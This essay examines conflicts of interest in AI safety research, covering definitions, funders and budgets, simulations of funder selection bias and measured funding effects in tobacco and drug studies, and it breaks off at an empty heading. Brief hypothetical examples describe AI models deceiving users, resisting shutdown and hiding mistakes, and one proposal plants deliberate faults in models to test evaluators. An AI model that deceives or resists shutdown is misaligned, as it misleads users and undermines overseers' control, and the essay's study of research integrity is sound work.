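# Conflicts of Interest and Financial Incentives in AI Safety Research

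## What a conflict of interest is and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers work in AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, and whoever pays them often has a stake in what they find. A company may sell the model being studied, for example, or a charity may raise money by warning about the danger it investigates. A conflict of interest is a situation in which such a stake could improperly influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. People in medicine have debated the idea for more than thirty years, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from that field.

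### Primary and secondary interests

Many medical writers have adopted the definition of a conflict of interest that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Under this definition, a conflict exists wherever professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. The primary interest is what the person's role obliges them to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or valid results for a researcher. A secondary interest is anything else the person stands to gain, such as income, promotion, prestige or a favour for a friend.

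In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, with Thompson among its members, reworded this definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. Nobody has to prove that the influence happened, or even that it usually happens. Neither version treats the secondary interest as shameful. Researchers need salaries, and the wish for recognition motivates a good deal of science. The concern is only how much weight such interests have in a professional decision.

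The law professor Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), thinks this vocabulary is worse than the older legal test, which grew out of the rules for trustees and others who hold power over someone else's affairs. Under that test, a conflict exists when a person has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and incentives or divided loyalties encourage them to breach it. Rodwin argues that talk of two "interests" makes a duty sound like one preference among several. His complaint is fair, but the two tests mostly identify the same situations, and the committee's has the practical advantage of including a way to grade conflicts.

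Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is worth a lot compared with what people in the profession normally earn, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The seriousness of the possible harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. A real conflict can therefore be too minor to need action.

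### Bias, misconduct and opinion

A conflict of interest makes distorted judgement, or bias, more likely. A researcher who has a conflict can still be right, and researchers can be badly biased without one. Once a gift or a shareholding has actually distorted someone's judgement, the National Academies treat the matter as a different offence, perhaps scientific misconduct or a kickback, which needs its own procedures. Holding an opinion is not a conflict of interest. Rodwin points out that wanting two incompatible things is not one either, unless one of them compromises an obligation.

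People with financial ties often reply that critics should judge their work, not their finances. Some opponents of conflict rules make a broader version of this argument, which the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest* sets out. They say that a financial tie does not prove bias, so institutions should look for bias directly and stop burdening honest people with forms. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely do so. They cannot see motives, research involves too many small decisions for anyone to review, and people competent to judge the result may only be able to do so after the harm is done. This seems right for AI safety too. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities decides which prompts to try, how persistent to be and when to stop, and readers of the final report see little of this.

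The labels "actual", "potential" and "perceived" are more confusing than useful. In common use, an actual conflict is one that has done harm, a potential conflict has not yet done any, and a perceived conflict is one that an observer thinks exists. *Why There Are No “Potential” Conflicts of Interest* (McCoy and Emanuel, 2017) rejects the distinction between actual and potential conflicts because any conflict is already a potential for bias, so a "potential conflict" would be the risk of a risk. The National Academies object to "perceived" because it lets uninformed or hostile observers create a conflict merely by suspecting one. Institutions still use these labels. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate "real or perceived" financial conflicts, but states that neither a conflict nor its appearance implies wrongdoing.

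### Three invented cases

Suppose a researcher at an AI company owns shares in it and reports that its newest model deceives users. She had a conflict of interest before she ran the test, and she still has one. Her report is good evidence that the shares did not decide this result, but much weaker evidence about their influence on her next result or on which experiments she never proposed. She also owes her employer loyalty, but the National Academies call a clash between two genuine duties a conflict of obligation. Her conflict of interest comes from the shares, and its severity depends on how much they are worth relative to her salary and on whether anyone outside the company checks her work.

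An academic might accept no money but study a company's model under an agreement that lets the company approve publication. Under MIT's rules he might have nothing to declare, because the policy covers, among other things, pay of more than $5,000 in a year from one outside body and any equity in a privately held company, and he has neither. Yet Rodwin counts in-kind goods among the rewards that create conflicts, and access to a model is an in-kind good. If future access depends on the company's goodwill, the academic has a reason to choose gentler questions and softer wording. Such dependence without payment is called soft capture. Refusing permission to publish is a different problem, because the company suppresses a finding even though the academic's own judgement may be sound.

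The third person is an analyst at a nonprofit that raises money by warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Her duty is to estimate the danger accurately, but her employer's income, and therefore her job, may depend on the estimate staying high. Her conflict is like the shareholder's, except that her incentive is to overstate the danger rather than understate it. MIT's $5,000 threshold applies equally to pay from nonprofits, so a professor who consulted for the analyst's nonprofit would face the same disclosure rule as one who consulted for a company. The analyst has this conflict whether or not she is sincere, so it is not evidence of insincerity. She probably has less money at stake than a large shareholder, but forecasting a catastrophe leaves a lot to her discretion, and it may take years before anyone can check the forecast.

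### Friendship, belief and reputation

The main dispute over the definition is whether interests other than money count. *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, from the World Association of Medical Editors, includes personal relationships, political and religious beliefs, institutional affiliations and "intellectual passion", meaning a fondness for positions one has already taken. The argument for including them is that a rivalry or a cause can bias judgement just as money can. Rodwin describes a proposal that scientists who ran a trial should declare an intellectual conflict before helping to write medical guidelines on the same treatment.

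Most published articles on the subject also take this view. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, collected 206 articles and found that 96 percent regarded non-financial interests as conflicts, while seven articles argued that they were not. The count should be read with some caution because nearly half of the articles were editorials, letters and similar commentary, only six discussed instances of such conflicts, and people who doubt that a category exists seldom write about it. In one case the review describes, Sage journals retracted three papers on abortion, partly because authors with ties to pro-life organisations had declared no conflict. The papers also contained errors in data analysis, so the case cannot show what effect the affiliations alone had. *Understanding “interests”*, which favours taking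 non-financial conflicts seriously, acknowledges that they have had less empirical study than financial ones, but reports growing evidence of harm.

The rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the UK's General Medical Council address only financial conflicts, according to *Beyond Money*, a paper on conscientious objection in medicine. The National Academies accept that other interests can corrupt just as much, but defend the focus on money because financial interests are easier to measure and regulate fairly.

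*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) offers three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict of interest. First, it must be possible in theory to eliminate the conflict, so an investigator's shares can count because she can sell them, but her training can't. Second, the bias must run in a consistent direction, as it does with industry sponsorship, whereas a scientist seeking glory may find it on either side of a question. Third, the influence can spread well beyond one individual. Belief and ambition don't meet these criteria. Friendship mostly does, since people predictably help their friends and can hand a decision to someone else, although its effects rarely spread far.

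Bero and Grundy also warn about how people use the wider definition. In *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005), a Scottish judge considered the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the research. They also cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. Each time a committee excluded an expert for an "intellectual conflict", the decision favoured industry, and no committee had excluded anyone for supporting a drug or device.

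The rule about direction works better for ambition than for ideology, because readers of a committed campaigner, for or against a technology, can guess which way the next paper will lean. The stronger reason for not counting belief as a conflict of interest is that nobody can divest from it, and the people with the fewest commitments tend to know the least, a difficulty that Bauer and colleagues found in the literature. Many people joined AI safety because they feared the technology, so recusal on grounds of belief would remove much of the expertise and leave the decision to people with different beliefs.

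A sensible set of conflict-of-interest rules would cover money, in-kind benefits and close personal ties. Reputation is a secondary interest that every researcher has, and it calls for recusal only in particular situations, such as reviewing a rival's paper. Researchers should state their beliefs openly, and should list any job or board seat at an organisation that campaigns for those beliefs on the disclosure form, because such a position is an external fact.

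### Where the work happens and who pays

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes as making sure AI acts as intended. Other researchers study what happens inside a model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, design ways to monitor systems that might misbehave, or work on the laws and institutions that should govern AI.

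Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams and pay them from revenue and investors' money, commonly with equity as well. There is no good public total for this spending, and the usual tallies of the field's funding count grants but omit it. It may well be their largest omission.

Nonprofits live mainly on philanthropy. The biggest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The best overview of the other donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which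 a grantmaking platform updates regularly. Its largest entries, as of November 1, 2026, are these:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no list of AI resilience grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since removed |
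| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Stated ceiling for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Goal in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected first round; no results published |

With the smaller funders included, the bulletin's rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 entries are hoped-for amounts. Totals differ even for a completed year of giving by the best-documented donor, Coefficient Giving. Its own figure for 2025 is $351 million, its public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund, and Manifund reaches $409 million by adding a second fund that covers other catastrophic risks. The database omits a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment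 organisation. The amount committed in a year can also differ from the amount spent, because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three.

An organisation often receives money from several of these donors at once. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters.

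Universities typically pay their professors, but outside grants support many of the projects. There is no reliable total for this funding either. A grant list still under the name Open Philanthropy includes $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, $3.6 million for research on AI trends at MIT and $885,000 for safety research at the University of Texas at Austin. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million in 2025, according to Manifund. Companies also contribute, sometimes in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

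Governments also run institutes, and their budgets are easier to trace. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*, the spending plan of the British science ministry (DSIT). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller, with $10 million allocated by Congress, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives the center's current funding as $11 million and the request for fiscal 2027 as $28 million. That request also covers the global adoption of American AI, so not all of the money would go to safety.

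Some funding also combines public and private money. According to the UK government, the UK institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 projects. A researcher with a grant from that fund may be paid partly with OpenAI's money, even though a government body awards the grant.

Funding has clearly grown, though the exact increase is uncertain. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, the 2019 figure counting only donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to give where they expect the most benefit. It is less clear which kind of funder now gives the most. *A genealogy of AI safety* argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the institute budgets do not support this. Even at two dollars to the pound,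 the British and American institutes together would have about $143 million a year, compared with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving alone reports for 2025. The essay also counts Canadian, Australian and European programmes, among others, but these would have to more than double the government total to match that one donor.

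## How money shapes research without anyone falsifying a result

These funders can affect what the field concludes without asking for a particular answer. They decide whom to hire and which questions to pay for. The researchers they support then choose how to design a study, whether to publish it, how to describe the result and whom to tell. Bias can enter at any of these steps even if every published number is accurate.

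### Choosing the researchers

Heart medicine provides the clearest example. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which set off most heart attacks. A cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead checked whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks, and drug companies paid for that kind of study. Morganroth had favoured this measure before he worked with industry, so companies had not paid him to adopt it. But their money helped researchers like him to publish many papers, write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels, and cardiologists without industry funding gradually adopted the same measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled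 his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner use the term "industrial selection" for a funder's support of honest researchers whose methods already favour it. To show that this needs no corruption, they simulated 20 researchers comparing two treatments, one that works 50 percent of the time and a company's product that works 45 percent of the time. Each researcher tests whichever treatment she currently thinks is better. She then uses her own results and those of her contacts to revise her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

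The researchers differ in how many trials they run and which methods they use, and some methods happen to overstate the performance of the company's product. Occasionally a researcher leaves the field, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The probability of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of total output. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the product's performance by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points, but the money never changes a recipient's method.

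Even modest company funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made this problem worse. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method. Adding a public funder that rewarded productive researchers made the problem worse still, because the company had already made the researchers it favoured productive. The public funder helped only if it ignored the trials that industry had paid for.

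A simple calculation shows the same thing without a simulation. Suppose a harm is real and 100 honest groups look for it. Fifty use a method that detects it 80 percent of the time, and fifty use one that detects it 20 percent of the time.

| Situation | Sensitive method | Weak method | Share of studies finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal output | 50 studies, 40 find harm | 50 studies, 10 find harm | 50% |
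| Funding triples the weak method's output | 50 studies, 40 find harm | 150 studies, 30 find harm | 35% |
| Weak method supplies 90% of studies | 8 of every 10 find harm | 18 of every 90 find harm | 26% |

In AI safety, for example, researchers might test whether a model deceives its users. Some groups might watch the model do several days of office work, which is the more sensitive method, while others question it in short chats. If a company gave free computing power only to the groups that used short chats, a reader who counted papers would eventually find almost three reporting no deception for every one that reported it, even though no group had changed its method or misreported a result.

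A weakness of Holman and Bruner's model is its assumption that the company knows from the start which scientists' methods favour it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) dropped that assumption in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*. Their simulated company makes half its funding choices at random and bases the rest on experience, funding scientists again when it likes their results. In simulations with 100 scientists and 400 rounds of funding, the company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when their methods varied widely, it could lead them to the false conclusion. Adding a second funder that picked scientists at random weakened the effect. The researchers suggest that public agencies explore funding lotteries. Most existing lotteries are open only to proposals that have passed a quality check.

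The scientists in both models accept each other's results and never ask why different methods disagree. Real scientists do ask, and many industry-funded cardiologists helped run the trial that exposed the heart drugs. The models show that selection can bias an honest field, but not how often it does. The bias depends largely on how many methods a funder can choose from. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that rules on which drugs may enter the market limit the problem by narrowing that range. AI safety researchers have no equally settled way to measure something like deception, so their funders probably have more methods to choose from.

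### From the question to the conclusion

Funders also set research agendas by influencing which questions researchers study. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because other causes of cancer drew attention away from cigarettes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) calls this industrial distraction. Its other examples include Coca-Cola's funding of research on inactivity and obesity, and a Facebook study that held users more responsible for polarisation than the company's algorithm. An AI company could similarly fund ten excellent studies of how criminals trick chatbots and none on whether its own training methods make models deceptive. Legislators would then know far more about bad users than about the product. A foundation that funds only research on extinction also sets an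 agenda, whatever its motives.

After researchers choose a question, the design of the study can make one answer more likely. When researchers at Twitter, now X, tested fact-checking notes written by users, they measured how much people shared a post after its note appeared. The notes seemed to work well by that measure, but most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring total sharing would have shown a much smaller effect. In a hypothetical AI case, an evaluator gives a model one hour and no software tools to break into a test computer. A report that the model failed would be accurate, but the model might have succeeded with a week and good tools.

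Organizations also filter research by choosing which results to publish. Facebook employees published a paper finding that removing hate groups' accounts reduced hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by the company on measures that failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this was the first measure Facebook tried or the first that worked. Nonprofits can filter results too. A hypothetical charity might put a model through 20 scenarios in which someone tries to shut it down, and publish only the three in which the model resists. All three transcripts would be genuine, but readers would badly overestimate how often the model resists.

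Researchers also have some freedom in how they interpret results. In a study of the 2020 US election, people who left Meta's platforms voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less, a result with a p-value of 0.015. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really no effect.) After a correction for having tested many outcomes, the figure was 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the researchers treated the result as not significant. Yet Meta had earlier published research on the benefits of its platform for well-being with a cut-off of 0.1. The contrast shows how one number can support two conclusions, though the correction is good practice and the contrast isn't evidence of bad faith. In an invented AI example, a model hides a mistake in 3 of 100 trials. Its developer could call it honest 97 percent of the time, and a campaign group could announce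 that it lies to its operators.

### Promoting the convenient results

A funder can also publicise the findings it likes without interfering in the research. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic under the name "selective sharing".

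In the model, scientists compare a familiar option that works half the time with a new one that is actually better. They test the option they prefer and share their data. Policymakers run no tests themselves. They start out sceptical of the new option, but they listen to some of the scientists and update correctly on whatever they hear. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and forwards to the policymakers only those in which the new option did badly. In many settings, every scientist became more than 99 percent sure that the new option was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was not.

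Weatherall and colleagues model how a policymaker's confidence in the truth changes on average as B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t), where B(t) is that confidence at round t. The scientists' evidence multiplies confidence by Y_S, which is always above 1, and the propagandist's selection of evidence multiplies it by Y_P, which is always below 1. If Y_P × Y_S is below 1, confidence falls further the longer the scientific debate lasts.

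Small studies help the propagandist most. If the new option really works 55 percent of the time, the chance that a study shows it succeeding in fewer than half of its trials is about 26 percent with 10 trials, about 13 percent with 100, and less than a tenth of a percent with 1,000. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, and when the real difference between the options was large. Adding scientists often left policymakers worse off if they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist had more misleading results to forward.

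The propagandist could also run studies and hide the unwelcome ones. With enough money for 1,000 trials, the best strategy was to treat each trial as a separate study and publish only the failures, which came to about 450 when the success rate was 55 percent. But sharing other people's work is cheaper and harder to detect. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reported one result from each side slowed the policymakers' progress towards the truth, though they still reached it.

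Suppose 40 university groups each run a small test of whether an AI model will help plan a cyberattack. A company's lobbyists could compile an accurate briefing from the ten most reassuring tests, and a campaign group could compile an equally accurate one from the ten most alarming. Legislators would be less gullible than the policymakers in the theoretical model, who never suspect that anyone has filtered the evidence. But they would have to guess how much to discount each briefing, and all 40 results would be much more useful to them.

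### Motivated reasoning and small gifts

Industrial selection can bias a field even if its members are indifferent to money. Most people do care about money, and it can also bias them through motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party changed people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed their own biased assessments.

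The best experiment on professionals concerns expert witnesses. In real trials, psychologists' risk scores for sex offenders tend to favour the side that hired them. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) explains that lawyers may pick sympathetic experts, or experts may drift towards whoever hires them. Only random assignment can separate these explanations, so Murrie, Boccaccini and their colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

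Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers trained experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists on two standard scoring tools and offered them paid work on what looked like a real legal case. Three weeks after the training, 108 experts returned to score case files at $100 each. A lawyer met them for 15 minutes and told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All of them scored the same offenders, but on a checklist for psychopathy, those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs, compared with the fewer than 3 percent expected from normal variation. The effect was smaller on the more standardised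 of the two tools.

Both groups earned the same fee, so the experiment measured the effect of belonging to a side and did not test whether more money means more bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some of the experts showed no bias. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to bias, participants typically named people unlike themselves; public employees, for example, suspected private practitioners.

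Selection happens among forensic psychologists too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 of them and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work only for the defence in capital cases. Just 18 people were in that group, and 140 would have worked for either side or for the court. Selection doesn't rule out influence after hiring, since a lawyer can hire a sympathetic expert whose sympathy then grows.

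Later experiments on allegiance have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to the defence, the prosecution side or the court in a mock abuse case. The groups' final ratings of the witness's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the witness more than those on the prosecution side did. A structured method for comparing rival hypotheses did not remove this difference. This suggests that, in AI safety, a checklist will not reliably protect an evaluator who feels part of a client's team.

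Gifts can create a similar sense of obligation. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) had students choose between two products on behalf of a client, after one product's supplier had given some of them a small gift. According to the American Economic Association, 740 undergraduates in Munich took part. The gifts strongly influenced recipients' choices, even though they understood what the giver wanted and had no other financial reason to return the favour. Malmendier and Schmidt warn that disclosing gifts or capping their size may not work. Free computing credits or a paid trip to a conference could plausibly have a similar effect on an AI researcher, although scientists have reputations to protect and may respond differently from students choosing products.

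Colleagues can also counteract this kind of bias. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, people playing auditors stopped showing the bias when their groups put social pressure on them to conform to group goals. The effect presumably depends on those goals, so such pressure may protect members' judgement in a safety team that admires people who find faults but not in one that celebrates product launches.

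### When a company also controls the data

Cigarette makers hid what they knew, but they couldn't stop hospitals from counting lung cancer patients. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies pose a harder problem because these companies control both the data on their products' effects and much of the funding for outside research. They compare this to a situation where only oil companies have data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and have good legal reasons to keep it private.

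Technology products also record what users do, so the companies are unusually likely to discover harm in ordinary business. Their staff work under confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. Outside academics depend on the companies for data they cannot cross-check. Researchers who joined a data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for the data, and had written several papers before anyone discovered that it omitted nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but a company has little incentive to prevent such errors.

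The most worrying example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues is the 2020 election study. Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to it, and every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the journal's editors or reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, a common safeguard against selective reporting, but this could not reveal undisclosed changes.

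The article compares Meta's 2024 research and development budget of $43.8 billion with $267 million in US federal grants over four years for research on misinformation. The comparison is poor because most of Meta's budget goes on building products. The article is also a Perspective, a journal's term for an argued opinion, and its examples do not measure how often such influence occurs. Its proposals include independent ethics review, legal rights of access to data, disclosure of companies' internal experiments and an international panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. Bak-Coleman declares past paid work for the United Nations, which is a minor tie but relevant to the last proposal.

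Most of the evidence is about social media and applies only partly to AI safety. Outsiders can test a released model themselves and repeat each other's tests, but they can't reconstruct what millions of people saw on Facebook. The argument is much stronger for unreleased models, training methods and records of how people use a system, which outsiders can study only if the company lets them.

### Better researchers or more convenient ones

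Funders can reasonably reply that they try to find the best people, and that if those people reach conclusions that suit the funder, the conclusions may simply be right. In AI, there is some evidence that company money goes to influential work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations, although they are also more insular and rely more heavily on recent research. But citations can't show whether funders are choosing the best people, because industrial selection would also produce highly cited researchers, since funding makes its recipients productive and their methods popular.

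Medicine offers a better test. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that industry-sponsored trials score at least as well as independent ones on standard quality checks, yet reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often. The quality scores support the funders' reply, but the conclusions are harder to reconcile with it, since good methods should also produce unfavourable results for a sponsor's product, unless companies mostly test products that really are better. Standard checks also miss some choices that matter, such as which drug to use for comparison.

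In the earlier example of 100 groups, a funder that wanted the most accurate work would triple the output of the sensitive method, and 65 percent of studies would find harm instead of 35 percent. This assumes the harm is real. If it weren't, a method that found harm 80 percent of the time would be the worse one, and a campaign group that favoured it would make the same mistake as a company that favours a weak test.

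Funding records could provide some evidence of whether funders choose researchers for the quality of their work or for their conclusions. If funders choose on quality, careful researchers should be as likely to keep their grants after reporting unwelcome results as after reporting welcome ones, and researchers chosen by funders with opposite interests should reach similar answers to the same question. Comparing people's work before and after they receive money would help to show whether they already held the funder's views or adopted them later. A lottery among equally qualified applicants would do this better, because chance would decide who got the money.

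AI safety also allows a more direct test than most fields do. An independent body could train some models with a known fault, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and others without it. Research groups with different funders would then examine the models without knowing which ones had the fault. If a company's grantees were better researchers, they would find more of the planted faults and raise fewer false alarms, but if the company had chosen them for convenient methods, they would miss faults that other groups caught.

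## Funding effects measured in tobacco, drug, nutrition and energy research

A funding effect is a statistical association between who paid for a study and what it found or concluded. Researchers in most fields cannot plant a known fault, so they use a cruder test. They collect published studies of a product, sort them by funder, and count how often each group reached a conclusion that suited the funder. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of clinical trials. The method works well in medicine because most trial reports declare their funding, and trials of similar treatments are often uniform enough to combine.

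### Tobacco

One of the largest funding effects on record is in research on passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles and compared the conclusions of authors with and without ties to the tobacco industry.

| Authors | Reviews concluding "not harmful" | All other reviews | Share concluding "not harmful" |
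|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Authors with tobacco ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful (94 percent versus 13 percent). This figure is a risk ratio. Many studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares the odds in two groups, where odds are the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it didn't. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for authors with tobacco ties and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for other authors, so the odds ratio was about 94.

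The odds ratio and the risk ratio both equal 1 when funding makes no difference. Otherwise the odds ratio is further from 1, and it can be much further when the outcome is common. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80 percent of trials with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only 1.15.

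After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds ratio was still 88, and none of those factors predicted the conclusion. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 16 to 477. It is wide because only two reviews in the industry group disagreed with the rest, but even an odds ratio of 16 is very high. The result doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, but in either case the reviews would have misled a legislator who read them.

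Outsiders know much about how cigarette companies operated because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal records. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which traces the industry's part in a study of secondhand smoke, notes that nobody could examine these methods without the millions of pages now public. Few other industries have had to release records on that scale.

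Research on e-cigarettes shows a similar pattern. In a blinded assessment by Pisinger, Godtfredsen and Bender, summarised by UCSF (2019), studies with an industry-related conflict of interest had 67 times the odds of finding no harm compared with studies without one (confidence interval 8 to 553). Only 7.7 percent of studies with tobacco industry ties found potential harm, while almost all papers without a conflict did. "Potential harm" is a low threshold, however, so the agreement among independent papers doesn't mean that e-cigarettes are very dangerous.

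On whether e-cigarettes help smokers to quit, however, industry money made no visible difference. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence, included trials with tobacco or vaping industry funding. When the reviewers repeated the analysis without those trials, they reached the same conclusions. Perhaps the contrast arises because deciding whether someone has stopped smoking takes much less judgement than deciding whether a chemical in vapour might be harmful.

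### Drug trials

The standard reference on funding effects in medicine is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues. It reviews 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

| How often studies had | Risk ratio, sponsored vs other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
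|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The effect is far smaller than in the tobacco reviews, but the estimate is much more precise. For harms, four papers are too few to distinguish a large effect from none. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

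Sponsored studies were better at blinding (concealing who receives which treatment) and equally good on the other standard checks of method. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up the findings.

A trial with a public sponsor may still have an investigator who consults for the drug's maker. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined 195 drug trials published in 2013 and found that 58 percent of the lead investigators had financial ties to the pharmaceutical industry. Such ties in publicly sponsored trials would tend to make the measured effect of industry sponsorship too small.

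A more serious problem is that companies may mostly sponsor trials of better drugs, or compare their drugs with weak rivals. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored studies can't separate these explanations, however many trials it includes.

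### The same drugs under different sponsors

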